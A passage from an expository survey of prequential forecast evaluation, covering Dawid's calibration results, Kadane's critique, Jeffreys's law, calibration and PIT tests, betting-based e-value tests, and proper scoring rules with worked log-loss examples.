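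Dawid advised treating one's own distribution like a computer program for medical diagnosis, relying on it while it works and changing or dropping it when its record turns bad. He accepted that this is incoherent and is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts. The conflict would disappear if some coherent distribution stayed calibrated whatever happened. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does.

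### Kadane's reply

Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, objected to the conclusions Dawid had drawn from it. He argued that coherence is a very mild requirement. A coherent person's beliefs are consistent with one another, but they can still be wrong about the weather. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent, though Kadane expected that within days something would happen to which this person had given probability zero.

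Kadane also stressed how much Dawid's forecaster has to specify. The forecaster needs a joint distribution over everything they might learn, including weather reports from other places and meteorological theories that nobody has yet proposed. They must state in advance the probability of rain given each possible combination. No human could do this, but Kadane thought that someone who had done it could reasonably expect to be calibrated in the end, because that amounts to expecting to learn everything about tomorrow's rain that can be learned.

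He asked what finite record should persuade such a forecaster that something was wrong. The theorem concerns a limit, which no finite run of outcomes can determine. The forecaster has also already decided how to respond to every possible run, including a bad one, so it is unclear why seeing a bad run should make the forecaster change anything.

Dawid's 1982 paper gives a partial answer. In practice, he wrote, one would choose in advance a finite event to which the distribution gives a probability close to zero, such as poor calibration over a long stretch of days, and doubt the distribution if that event happened. He compared this to an ordinary significance test and admitted that he could see no clear principles for applying the method in detail. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, agreed with Kadane about limits, calling it a potentially serious difficulty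 that a definitive test typically needs infinitely many observations.

Kadane's argument lets real forecasters avoid the problem, since they have never stated a complete distribution and so break no commitment by recalibrating. It helps the theory less, because a forecaster who recalibrates in this way is no longer the coherent Bayesian that the theory takes as its model. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, by the philosopher Gordon Belot, makes a similar distinction. Statisticians who use Bayesian methods as a practical tool have no special problem, but anyone who believes that rationality demands coherence must also hold that it demands certainty of success at a task where failure is possible.

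### Why calibrated forecasters must converge

A forecaster can be calibrated without believing that they are. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, started from the actual record and asked what follows if two forecasters are both calibrated on the same sequence.

Whether forecasts count as calibrated, and whether calibrated forecasters must agree, depends on how many selections of dates the forecasts have to pass. Requiring them to pass every selection is too strict. For any sequence of weather, some list of dates contains exactly the rainy days. If an assessor wrote down that list beforehand by luck, the selection would be admissible. A forecaster who gave the true probabilities would usually fail on it, because it would rain on every selected day.

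Dawid therefore limited the selections to computable ones, meaning those that a computer program could carry out. These can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because the programs can. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each selection has probability zero of showing miscalibration, and because the selections can be numbered, the probability that any of them does is also zero. A forecaster who uses the true distribution therefore passes all the computable selections with probability one. For a coin with a constant forecast, this criterion reduces to an older definition of randomness by Richard von Mises, who required the frequency of heads to stay the same in subsequences chosen without looking at the outcomes they include.

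Dawid showed that if two computable forecasting systems are both calibrated on every computable selection from the sequence that occurs, the difference between their forecasts tends to zero.

Suppose the difference between Ann's and Ben's forecasts does not shrink to zero. Then their forecasts differ by at least some fixed gap, say 10 percentage points, on infinitely many days. One of them, say Ann, must give the higher forecast on infinitely many of these days. An assessor selects the days on which Ann's probability of rain exceeds Ben's by at least 10 points. The selection is admissible because both forecasts are available before the weather is known, and a program can make it because both forecasting systems are computable. Ann's average forecast on these days is at least 10 points above Ben's. The frequency of rain can't match both averages, so at least one of the two is miscalibrated.

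When rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain differs by 50 points every day from one who predicts perfectly. Both can be calibrated overall, but it always rains on the days when the perfect forecaster gives the higher probability.

The argument uses only the forecasts and outcomes on the sequence that occurred. As Dawid points out, the two systems may disagree completely about what would have happened on any other sequence.

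### Objective probabilities that depend on information

If all calibrated computable forecasters end up agreeing, their shared values do not depend on which forecaster we choose. Dawid proposed in 1985 that these values could count as the correct, objective probabilities for that sequence. Under this proposal, an individual forecast is objective because it belongs to a long series of forecasts that agree with frequencies on every selection. This requires no hidden physical tendency to rain and no repetition of the same day under identical conditions.

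The values of calibrated forecasts depend on what information the forecasters use. Suppose one forecaster sees only past rainfall and gives a 40 percent chance of rain every day. Another also has a barometer, and gives 70 percent on half of the days and 10 percent on the other half. Both can be fully calibrated relative to their own information, although their forecasts never converge. Checking only the days with low pressure would show that the first forecaster is miscalibrated on those days, but selecting them requires barometer readings that this forecaster didn't have. Still, on days when the less informed forecaster gives 40 percent, the better informed forecasts must average 40 percent in the long run, as they do here.

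A person who thinks the weather is fully determined can therefore still forecast a 40 percent chance of rain. With enough information, the calibrated forecasts would all approach 0 or 100 percent, but nobody has that much, and the calibrated forecasts based on less information usually lie in between.

*On Individual Risk* applies this to decisions about releasing prisoners. Suppose an assessor knows only which of the nine categories of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide a prisoner falls into. The assessor then gives everyone in a category the same probability of reoffending, and calibration requires that probability to equal the category's actual reoffending rate. An assessor with more detailed information would give the same prisoner a different probability, and neither figure is the true risk. Dawid suggests that a court might choose to rely on a few simple characteristics, because forecasts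 based on them are easier to keep calibrated.

Several things limit how much objectivity this provides:

- The agreement holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change the first thousand forecasts at will and remain calibrated, so the theorem never fixes the probability of rain on one particular day.
- No computable procedure can find the agreed values for every sequence, and for some sequences no computable forecaster is calibrated at all.
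- The trials have to form a single sequence. Dawid wrote in 2004 that the order in which one puts them hardly matters in the long run. By 2014 he saw a potentially serious problem: when many students resit many examinations, different orderings of the results may lead to calibration requirements that contradict each other.

Dawid's language became more cautious over time. In his 1985 paper he wrote of correct objective forecasts, but in a footnote to *On Individual Risk* he denied that objective individual risks exist. The two positions are compatible if "objective" describes the whole run of forecasts and not any single one. A forecaster who has passed many tests can then expect their forecasts to be close to those of others who have passed the same tests, which gives an outsider some reason to trust the next forecast.

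### Jeffreys's law

Dawid named this kind of convergence after Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and a founder of Bayesian statistics. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) quotes the 1938 passage that Dawid had in mind, in which Jeffreys wrote that once a law has fitted a large body of data without systematic discrepancy, the probability of a further inference from it approaches certainty "whether the law is true or not". Dawid called his own reading of this "admittedly distorted". In his version, if two theories can never be distinguished using the data, there is no need to distinguish them, because they end up making the same predictions.

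For example, two theories might both treat the tosses of a coin as independent but give heads different probabilities. One gives 1/2 on every toss. The other gives 1/2 + 1/(i+2) on toss i, which is 5/6 on the first toss, 0.51 on the 98th and ever closer to 1/2 after that. Dawid shows that any event with probability one under one such theory also has probability one under the other if the squared differences between their probabilities have a finite sum. They do here, so no amount of tossing will decisively favour one theory. The choice between them hardly matters to someone betting on the millionth toss, where their probabilities differ by less than one in a million.

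Some versions of Jeffreys's law replace calibration with a competition. *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction* (Dawid and Vovk, 2009) adds a third player, Sceptic, who sees two predictors' forecasts before making one. With squared error as the penalty, Sceptic can forecast the midpoint. If the two forecasts are a and b, then whatever the outcome, the midpoint's penalty is lower than the average of the predictors' penalties by exactly (a − b)²/4. For forecasts of 30 and 50 percent, the difference is 0.01 per trial. If the predictors keep disagreeing by that much, Sceptic's total advantage over their average grows without limit, so at least one of them must be doing badly compared with Sceptic.

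Dawid and Vovk prove strong versions of the law for log loss and for squared error with bounded outcomes and forecasts, in which either the forecasts converge or Sceptic's lead over one particular predictor grows to infinity. The strong version fails for absolute error. Suppose one predictor always forecasts 0, the other always forecasts 1, and a fair coin decides the outcome. Every forecast between 0 and 1 then has an expected penalty of 1/2, so Sceptic has no strategy that guarantees an ever-growing lead over either predictor, although the predictors never agree. Only a weaker version holds for absolute error, in which the predictor who is far behind Sceptic may change from time to time.

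Vovk extended the law to forecasts of the entire future, which Dawid had said he did not know how to handle. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved in 1962 that two such forecasters come to agree if every event that one considers impossible is also impossible for the other. Vovk dropped this assumption and let Sceptic bet against both forecasters without ever going into debt. Sceptic has a strategy that makes at least one of the two betting accounts grow without limit unless the forecasts converge. Some results about one-step-ahead forecasts apply to finite records, but Vovk knew of none for forecasts of the entire future, so there is no known bound on how long two successful long-range forecasters can disagree.

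## How can forecasts be tested when the source of the data is unknown?

To answer Kadane's question about finite records, an assessor needs to know how often a record this bad would occur if the forecasts were right. Three tests work without a stated joint distribution because their results behave the same way, or nearly so, under every joint distribution the forecasts and outcomes might have. They therefore satisfy both the strong and weak prequential principles.

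### Adding up the errors

In 1993 Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid proposed a test for events that either happen or do not. It compares the number of events with the number that the forecasts implied:

Z = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The symbols have the same meaning as in the calibration theorem. As in its proof, the errors of correct forecasts have an expected value of zero, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). No error can exceed 1 in size, so once the total variance is large, no single trial has much influence. Z is then approximately standard normal, by a central limit theorem for martingales, and falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

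The outcomes may depend on one another in any way. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) contrasts this with David Spiegelhalter's 1986 test, which assumes the forecasts are independent of each other. That assumption fails in most real records because forecasters normally use earlier outcomes.

The assessor has to be careful about when to calculate Z. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin every day until Z first reaches 2, and from then on always shows tails. A forecaster who knows this correctly gives heads a probability of 1/2 until that day and 0 afterwards. With a fair coin, Z eventually reaches 2 with probability one, and after that neither sum in the formula changes. An assessor who calculates Z after a very large number of days will almost certainly find it at 2 or above, and will reject a perfect forecaster.

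Dawid and Vovk avoid this by choosing a level B in advance and waiting until the accumulated variance Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) first exceeds it. They then divide the sum of the errors by √B to get Z. With the coin machine and a large B, the variance usually stops growing before it exceeds B, so the assessor never reaches a verdict. Under any joint distribution, the chance of reaching a verdict and finding Z outside ±1.96 is at most about 5 percent when B is large.

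Suppose B = 16 and a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on 40 days and a 30 percent chance on 60, including the last. Each 10 percent forecast adds 0.09 to the variance and each 30 percent forecast adds 0.21. The total is 15.99 after 99 days and 16.2 after 100, so the assessor stops on day 100. The forecasts add up to 4 + 18 = 22 wet days. If it rained on 31, Z is (31 − 22)/√16 = 2.25. A standard normal value is at least that far from zero, in either direction, 2.4 percent of the time.

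Errors that cancel out do not affect Z. Suppose it rained on 9 of the 10 percent days, where the forecasts implied 4, and on 13 of the 30 percent days, where they implied 18. The total is 22, as the forecasts implied, so Z is zero. An assessor who had decided beforehand to check the two kinds of day separately would get Z values of 2.64 and −1.41. Their squares add up to 8.9, and the sum of two squared standard normal values is that large only 1.2 percent of the time.

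Another way to catch such errors is to weight them. The weights may depend on anything known before the outcome, and Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid suggested basing them on a rival's forecasts. Suppose a rival says 20 percent every day, and the weight is the rival's forecast minus the forecaster's. The weight is then +0.1 on the 10 percent days and −0.1 on the 30 percent days, so the two sets of errors add up instead of canceling. The weighted sum is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.40, so Z is about 2.5 for the same record that gave zero before.

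Dawid's slides also use Z to test a model whose parameter is unknown. When the forecasts come from a system that learns the parameter efficiently, such as a Bayesian one, Z is approximately standard normal whatever the parameter's true value.

### Where each outcome falls in its forecast

For a quantity such as temperature, a forecaster can issue a whole distribution. Let Fᵢ(x) be the forecast probability that outcome i will be x or less. The probability integral transform, or PIT, replaces each outcome with uᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ). If the forecast is normal with mean 18 degrees and standard deviation 2, and the temperature turns out to be 20, then u is 0.84.

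If the forecasts are right, these values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An outcome has a one-tenth chance of falling in the lowest tenth of a correct forecast, and likewise for every other fraction. This is true after every possible history, so the earlier values give no information about the next. The result is exact for any number of continuous forecasts, whereas the normal distribution of Z is an approximation.

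In Dawid and Vovk's Example 6, the autoregressive and independent models issue identical forecasts, so they produce the same values, which are all 0.977 after the first. A uniform sample would not repeat one value like this, so an assessor would reject both models for the same reason.

A histogram of the values often shows what is wrong with the forecasts. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the forecasts were too narrow, a hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope means they were biased. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a formal check of uniformity. It compares each number between 0 and 1 with the share of values below it, and uses the largest difference as the test statistic. It doesn't check independence, which needs a separate test.

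With discrete outcomes, the probability integral transform needs added randomness (Gneiting and Resin, 2021, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*). If the forecast is a 30 percent chance of rain, the assessor draws the transform's value, u, at random between 0 and 0.7 if the day is dry, and between 0.7 and 1 if it is wet.

Uniform PIT values do not guarantee good forecasts. Gneiting and Resin discuss an "unfocused" forecaster whose forecasts are wrong every day but still produce uniform values. Suppose each day's temperature, measured from the seasonal norm, is the sum of two independent standard normal parts, and the forecaster knows the first part, μ. The right forecast is N(μ, 1). The forecaster instead tosses a coin and issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + 2, 1) after heads, or of N(μ, 1) and N(μ − 2, 1) after tails. The PIT values tend to be low after heads and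 high after tails, but overall they are exactly uniform. If the days are independent, so are the PIT values, and no test that uses only those values can detect the errors.

An assessor who also looks at the forecasts can see that, on days when the forecast is centred above the seasonal norm, the temperature averages 0.68 degrees below the centre of the forecast. The coin came up heads on most of those days.

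A forecaster who ignores μ and issues N(0, 2) every day also gets independent uniform values. Like the rain forecaster without a barometer, this forecaster is calibrated relative to less information.

### Betting against the forecaster

The third test measures how much money a gambler can make at the forecaster's odds, starting with £1 and never risking debt. Dawid and Vovk call the gambler's capital a farthingale if, after every history, its average next value under the issued forecast equals its present value. This is the martingale condition, except that the average is computed from the issued forecast alone instead of from an outside joint distribution.

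One way to bet is to make rival forecasts. The gambler chooses a probability q(x) for each possible outcome x, and the bet multiplies the capital by q(x)/p(x) if x occurs. This is fair at the forecaster's odds, because the average factor is

Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

After several rounds, the capital is the product of the q's divided by the product of the p's. If both sets of forecasts come from joint distributions, this is the likelihood ratio statisticians use to compare the two distributions. Dawid and Vovk note that every positive farthingale starting at 1 has this form, so choosing stakes is equivalent to choosing rival forecasts.

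Suppose the forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day and the gambler believes it is 50 percent. A wet day multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.5/0.3, or 5/3, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or 5/7.

| Day | Weather | Factor | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 5/3 | £1.67 |
| 2 | Dry | 5/7 | £1.19 |
| 3 | Wet | 5/3 | £1.98 |
| 4 | Wet | 5/3 | £3.31 |
| 5 | Dry | 5/7 | £2.36 |
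| 6 | Wet | 5/3 | £3.94 |

Whether £3.94 is much evidence depends on how often a gambler would reach that amount by betting against correct forecasts. Suppose the gambler stops betting once the capital reaches some amount c. Stopping means staking nothing, so the bets remain fair and the expected capital after n days is still 1. Let a be the probability that the gambler has reached c by then. In those cases the capital is at least c, and otherwise it is at least zero, so the expected capital is at least c × a. Since the expected capital is 1, a is at most 1/c. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching c is at most 1/c. Jean Ville published this inequality in 1939.

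The bound is exact and applies to every joint distribution that forecaster and nature might share. Dawid and Vovk measure mismatch as one divided by the highest capital reached. After the six days above, this measure is 0.25, which is weak evidence of a mismatch. The gambler would need to reach £20 to reject the forecasts at the 5 percent level and £100 at the 1 percent level.

The gambler must choose q before seeing the outcome. With hindsight, the best constant forecast for these six days is 4/6, which would have produced £5.53. Dixit and Martin (2024) point out in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion* that ratios lack the guarantee when their numerator is maximised with hindsight.

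### Choosing the bet

How much a gambler wins depends on how well he identifies the forecaster's error. In the earlier example of 100 days, the forecaster said 10 percent on 40 days and 30 percent on the other 60. One gambler thinks every forecast is 10 points too low, so he says 20 percent when the forecaster says 10, and 40 percent when the forecaster says 30. Another thinks the forecaster exaggerates the differences between days, so he says 20 percent every day.

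| Wet days | Z | Gambler who adds 10 points | Gambler who always says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of the 10% days, 23 of the 30% days | 2.25 | £14.72 | £0.07 |
| 9 of the 10% days, 13 of the 30% days | 0 | £0.40 | £36.31 |

These final amounts do not depend on the order of the wet and dry days. Each gambler does well on one record and loses most of their money on the other, although both records cast doubt on the forecasts.

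The size of the bet also matters. Suppose the forecaster always says 30 percent and the true chance of rain is 50 percent. A gambler who says 50 percent gains about 9 percent a day in the long run, and typically takes about five weeks to reach £20. A gambler who says 70 percent is right that the forecasts are too low but stakes too much. Wet days multiply the capital by 7/3 and dry days by 3/7, so it doesn't grow in the long run. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022) that capital grows fastest when the gambler's probabilities are the true ones. A gambler who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses everything, which ends the test.

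A gambler who doesn't know what is wrong with the forecasts can split the money between strategies. With 50p on each of the two strategies in the table, the gambler would finish with £7.40 on the first record and £18.35 on the second. An even split between two strategies always leaves the gambler with at least half of what the better one alone would have produced. Dixit and Martin extend this idea to independent observations from one unknown distribution by spreading the bet over a very flexible mixture of distributions and updating the mixture after each observation. Under their conditions, when the hypothesis is false, the capital grows at the best possible rate, to a first approximation.

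Betting often needs more data than a conventional test. On the first record, £14.72 corresponds to a significance level of 6.8 percent, while Z gives 2.4 percent. Passing a betting test also doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything, whatever the bets. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, showed that a forecaster who randomises can pass any given set of tests.

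### A game with no distribution behind it

The bound on the gambler's capital still refers to a joint distribution, even if nobody has to know it. Dawid and Vovk removed the distribution altogether by describing forecasting as a game with three players. In each round:

1. Forecaster announces a probability pᵢ.
2. Statistician buys any number Hᵢ of tickets at a price of pᵢ each. The number can be negative, which means selling them.
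3. Nature reveals xᵢ, and each ticket pays £1 if it is 1 and nothing if it is 0.

Statistician's capital changes by Hᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ). Forecaster and Nature may choose any moves, with or without a strategy, and all three players see every move.

A limit theorem in this setting is a claim that Statistician has a winning strategy. To win the game for calibration, Statistician must never go into debt, and either the average error must tend to zero or Statistician's capital must grow to infinity. A winning strategy therefore guarantees that Forecaster will either be calibrated or lose an unlimited amount of money.

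A simple strategy of this kind stakes a fixed fraction of the capital. Suppose Forecaster always says 30 percent and it rains on 400 of 1,000 days. If Statistician buys 0.05 tickets for every pound held, a wet day multiplies the capital by 1.035 and a dry day by 0.985. Starting with £1, Statistician ends with about £109.

More generally, let the fraction be ε. Because ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² for any t between −1/2 and 1/2, the logarithm of the capital after n days is at least n × (ε × average error − ε²). If the average error keeps returning to 2ε or more, the capital keeps reaching at least e^(ε²n), which grows without limit as n increases. Statistician doesn't know the size or direction of the error in advance, and so divides the first £1 among accounts with ε equal to 1/2, −1/2, 1/4, −1/4 and so on. At least one account becomes arbitrarily large unless the average error tends to zero. Statistician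 can protect winnings by setting some aside each time an account doubles.

The ordinary theorem follows from the game. If the outcomes come from a joint distribution and Forecaster uses it, Statistician's capital is a nonnegative martingale, which grows to infinity with probability zero. The average error must therefore tend to zero with probability one. The argument works for every distribution at once, which helps explain why so many tests satisfy the strong prequential principle. Infinite capital doesn't imply that the average error fails to tend to zero, though. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026), which applies a similar game to experiments in quantum physics, notes that the bettor can also become infinitely rich when the frequencies converge.

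Dawid and Vovk also consider events that are likely but not certain. If Statistician can start with 5p and always reach £1 when an event fails to happen, the event has a "prequential probability" of at least 95 percent. The starting capital that guarantees Statistician £1 whenever the assessor stops with Z outside ±1.96 approaches 5p as the level B grows. They prove a similar result for the PIT, so betting strategies justify all three tests.

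Vovk (1993), in *Forecasting Point and Continuous Processes*, uses an example to show why one might want probability without an overall distribution. People turn a chandelier's brightness up and down, and the hypothesis is that its bulbs burn out at a rate equal to the brightness. An ordinary analysis would need a probability that the chandelier is off at a given time, which depends on what people decide to do. In Vovk's approach, the hypothesis means only that nobody can make much money by betting against those rates.

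Vovk tests a forecaster of earthquake rates in the same way, except that the assessor waits until the forecast rates add up to a chosen number of earthquakes rather than for a chosen variance, as in the Z test. If the rates are right, the number of earthquakes observed by then has a Poisson distribution with the chosen number as its mean. If that mean is ten, the probability of twenty or more earthquakes is about 0.35 percent.

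The betting and ordinary versions of probability often agree. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) explains this by the order of play. In the ordinary version, the player who controls the outcomes first commits to a probability distribution, and the gambler responds. In the betting version, the gambler first commits to a strategy that must work against every sequence of outcomes. The two versions agree when neither player gains by going second, and Frongillo proves general conditions under which this holds in games of finite length.

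Frongillo finds both versions in the 1654 exchange between Pascal and Fermat about how to divide the prize in an unfinished contest. Suppose the winner of a best-of-three match gets $100, and one player has lost the first game. Fermat's method lists the four equally likely results of the next two games. The trailing player wins the match in one of them, so should get $25. Pascal's method works backwards. The trailing player's position would be worth $50 after winning the next game, because the players would be level, and nothing after losing it, so it is worth $25 now.

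### Tests that can stop at any time

The capital bound holds over the entire path, so the gambler may check the capital every day and stop on any day. Most conventional tests don't allow this. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a t-test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent on 600 forecasts. When the analyst also tested after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result, the t-test falsely rejected 12 percent of the time. Their betting test kept its error guarantee but usually had less power than the t-test.

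Statisticians now discuss such tests in terms of e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The factor q(x)/p(x) in a single bet is an example. Multiplying the factors from successive bets gives an e-process, which remains an e-value whenever the analyst stops. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) stresses that the decision to stop may use only data already seen. One divided by an e-value can serve as a p-value, usually a conservative one.

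*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) traces the core ideas to work Vovk published in 1993, which Shafer and Vovk followed with books in 2001 and 2019. The current version of the game renames Statistician as Skeptic and Nature as Reality. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the approach attracted little interest until about 2017, when general methods appeared for testing hypotheses that allow many distributions. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, lists online experiments and continually updated meta-analyses among the approach's uses.

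Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, combined betting with the PIT. In simulations, their tests had power competitive with that of existing tests that do not allow early stopping. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the method to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. After each month, they fit a flexible curve from the beta family to all the PIT values so far and use it to bet on the next one. If earlier values have clustered in the middle, the bet pays when the next value is in the middle too. They place no bets on the first ten values, and they skip any value of exactly 0 or 1, which could wipe out the capital.

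One model predicts US inflation one month ahead from a few factors common to many economic series. Over about 470 months, its PIT values looked almost perfectly uniform, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.97. Yet during the 1990s, the capital of the bettor betting against the forecasts had risen from 1 to around 10,000, far above the 100 needed to reject them at the 1 percent level. The forecasts were too wide in those years and too narrow in the early 2000s, and the two errors cancelled over the full period.

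The capital then fell in the early 2000s, although the forecasts were still wrong. The fitted curve still reflected the 1990s, so the bets were on values in the middle when too many were landing at the ends. Falling capital therefore doesn't mean that a forecaster has improved. For one machine-learning model of euro area inflation, the capital rose to about 100 early on, then dropped below 1 and stayed there most of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full record gave a p-value of 0.004, so a tester who had set the threshold slightly higher would have missed a problem that the conventional test found.

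Other recent work studies how to choose the bets. *Bet on Features* (2026) audits forecasts of quantiles, such as a level that the outcome should stay below 90 percent of the time. It lets the auditor base bets on a particular feature of each case. If those bets make enough money, the auditor learns that the forecasts fail and which feature the failure is related to. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) chooses bets according to how much the tester values an early rejection. It proves that when the hypothesis and its alternative are both single known distributions, multiplying the payoffs of one-round bets does as well as any other e-process.

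### Overlapping and revised forecasts

When forecasts are made several periods ahead, several bets are open at once. Arnold and colleagues therefore use several accounts, so that each has only one bet open at a time. For forecasts three months ahead, one account holds the bets on forecasts from January, April, July and October, another holds those on forecasts from February, May and so on, and a third holds the rest.

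The 1/c bound applies to each account but not to their average. To reject at the 1 percent level, the tester averages the highest value that each account has reached, and the result must be at least 100 × e × ln(h), where h is the number of months ahead and e is 2.718…. That is about 299 for three months and 675 for twelve. The tester also has fewer forecasts to learn from in each account. Grob and colleagues found that the test often lost power at longer horizons, although it still produced overwhelming evidence against some models during the 2008 financial crisis and the inflation surge after the pandemic.

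A forecaster may also revise the forecast of a single event many times, as when a central bank updates its forecast of next year's inflation every quarter. PIT tests suit a series with a new outcome for each forecast. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proposes a test for repeated revisions, based on the requirement that the forecasts form a martingale. This means that if a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance today, tomorrow's probability should also be 60 percent on average. Forecasts fail this condition if upward revisions tend to be followed by more upward revisions, and an assessor can detect this before the event happens.

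## How are competing forecasting systems compared?

An assessor with two sets of forecasts for the same outcomes usually wants to know which set was better, even if both would fail the tests described so far. The usual method is to give each forecast a penalty, or loss, that depends on the outcome, and then add up the losses. If L(x, f) is the loss for forecast f when the outcome is x, Dawid defines the cumulative loss after n trials as

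Lₙ = L(x₁, f₁) + L(x₂, f₂) + … + L(xₙ, fₙ)

The system with the lower total score has the better record. The total depends only on the issued forecasts and the outcomes, so the comparison satisfies the weak prequential principle.

### Losses that reward honesty

Some losses give forecasters a reason to misreport what they believe. Suppose a forecaster knows the chance of rain is 70 percent, and the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.3, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

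A rule for scoring forecasts is proper if the true probability always has the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The success rate, which measures how often the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, is proper but not strictly proper. When the chance of rain is 70 percent, a forecast of 51 or 99 percent scores as well as one of 70 percent.

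Log loss is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A forecast that gives a 0.7 probability of rain has a log loss of 0.36 nats if it rains and 1.20 nats if it doesn't.

Two strictly proper losses can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose it rains on 1 of 100 days. One forecaster gives a 0.01 percent chance of rain every day and another gives 5 percent. The first has the lower total Brier score, 1.00 against 1.15, but the higher total log loss, 9.22 against 8.07, because the penalty for a near-certain forecast that turns out wrong is much larger under log loss. The assessor therefore has to choose the loss before looking at the results.

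### Log loss and likelihood

Log loss has a special place in the theory because of a short calculation. Let p(xᵢ | past) be the probability a system gave to the outcome of trial i. The cumulative log loss is

Lₙ = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of these forecasts is the probability that the system's joint distribution gives to the whole sequence. So

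Lₙ = −ln p(x₁, …, xₙ)

Under the logarithmic score, a forecasting system's cumulative loss is minus the log-likelihood of its joint distribution. The difference between two systems' cumulative losses is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Dawid points out that this ratio is meaningful even when neither distribution generated the data, because it compares the two systems' forecasting records.

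For a Bayesian system with prior π, the joint distribution is an average over the parameter, so the total is

Lₙ = −ln ∫ p_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) π(θ) dθ

The integral is the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, therefore shows which model's Bayesian system better forecast the data one outcome at a time.

### Scoring the eight forecasts

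The table shows the log loss of four systems on the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The third always forecasts 0.75, which is the share of ones in the whole sequence and the best fixed probability in hindsight. The fourth is the maximum likelihood plug-in, with a first forecast of 1/2 by convention.

| Trial | Outcome | Laplace's rule | Always 0.5 | Always 0.75 | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
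| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 1.386 | ∞ |
| 4 | 1 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.223 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.792 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.336 |
| Total | | 5.53 | 5.55 | 4.50 | ∞ |

The probabilities that Laplace's rule gave to the eight outcomes multiply to 1/252, so its total log loss is −ln(1/252), or 5.53 nats. The marginal likelihood gives the same product in one step, since ∫₀¹ θ⁶(1−θ)² dθ = 1/252. Laplace's rule beats the fair coin by less than 0.02 nats. A gambler who used its forecasts to bet at the fair coin's odds would have turned £1 into about £1.02.

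After two 1s, the plug-in assigned probability zero to a 0, so its loss when the 0 occurred is minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite. Its total loss stays infinite however good its later forecasts are.

Grünwald and de Rooij (2018), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, solve this by adding a "fake initial outcome" that the estimator treats as part of the data. With a value of 1/2, the forecast becomes (r + 1/2)/(n + 1), which is never 0 or 1, and the total loss on this sequence is 5.80. Laplace's rule amounts to adding two imaginary outcomes, a 1 and a 0. Another solution is to forecast 1/2 until both a 1 and a 0 have occurred, then switch to r/n, which gives a total loss of 5.12.

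### The price of learning a parameter

The log loss of Laplace's rule is 1.03 nats higher than that of the fixed forecast of 0.75, because the rule estimates the probability from the data as they arrive, while 0.75 was chosen after the outcomes were known. This excess loss follows a regular pattern.

Suppose the trials are independent with probability θ of a 1, and a system forecasts θ̂. Its expected loss on the next trial exceeds that of a forecaster who knows θ by

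θ ln(θ/θ̂) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − θ̂)) ≈ (θ̂ − θ)² / (2θ(1 − θ))

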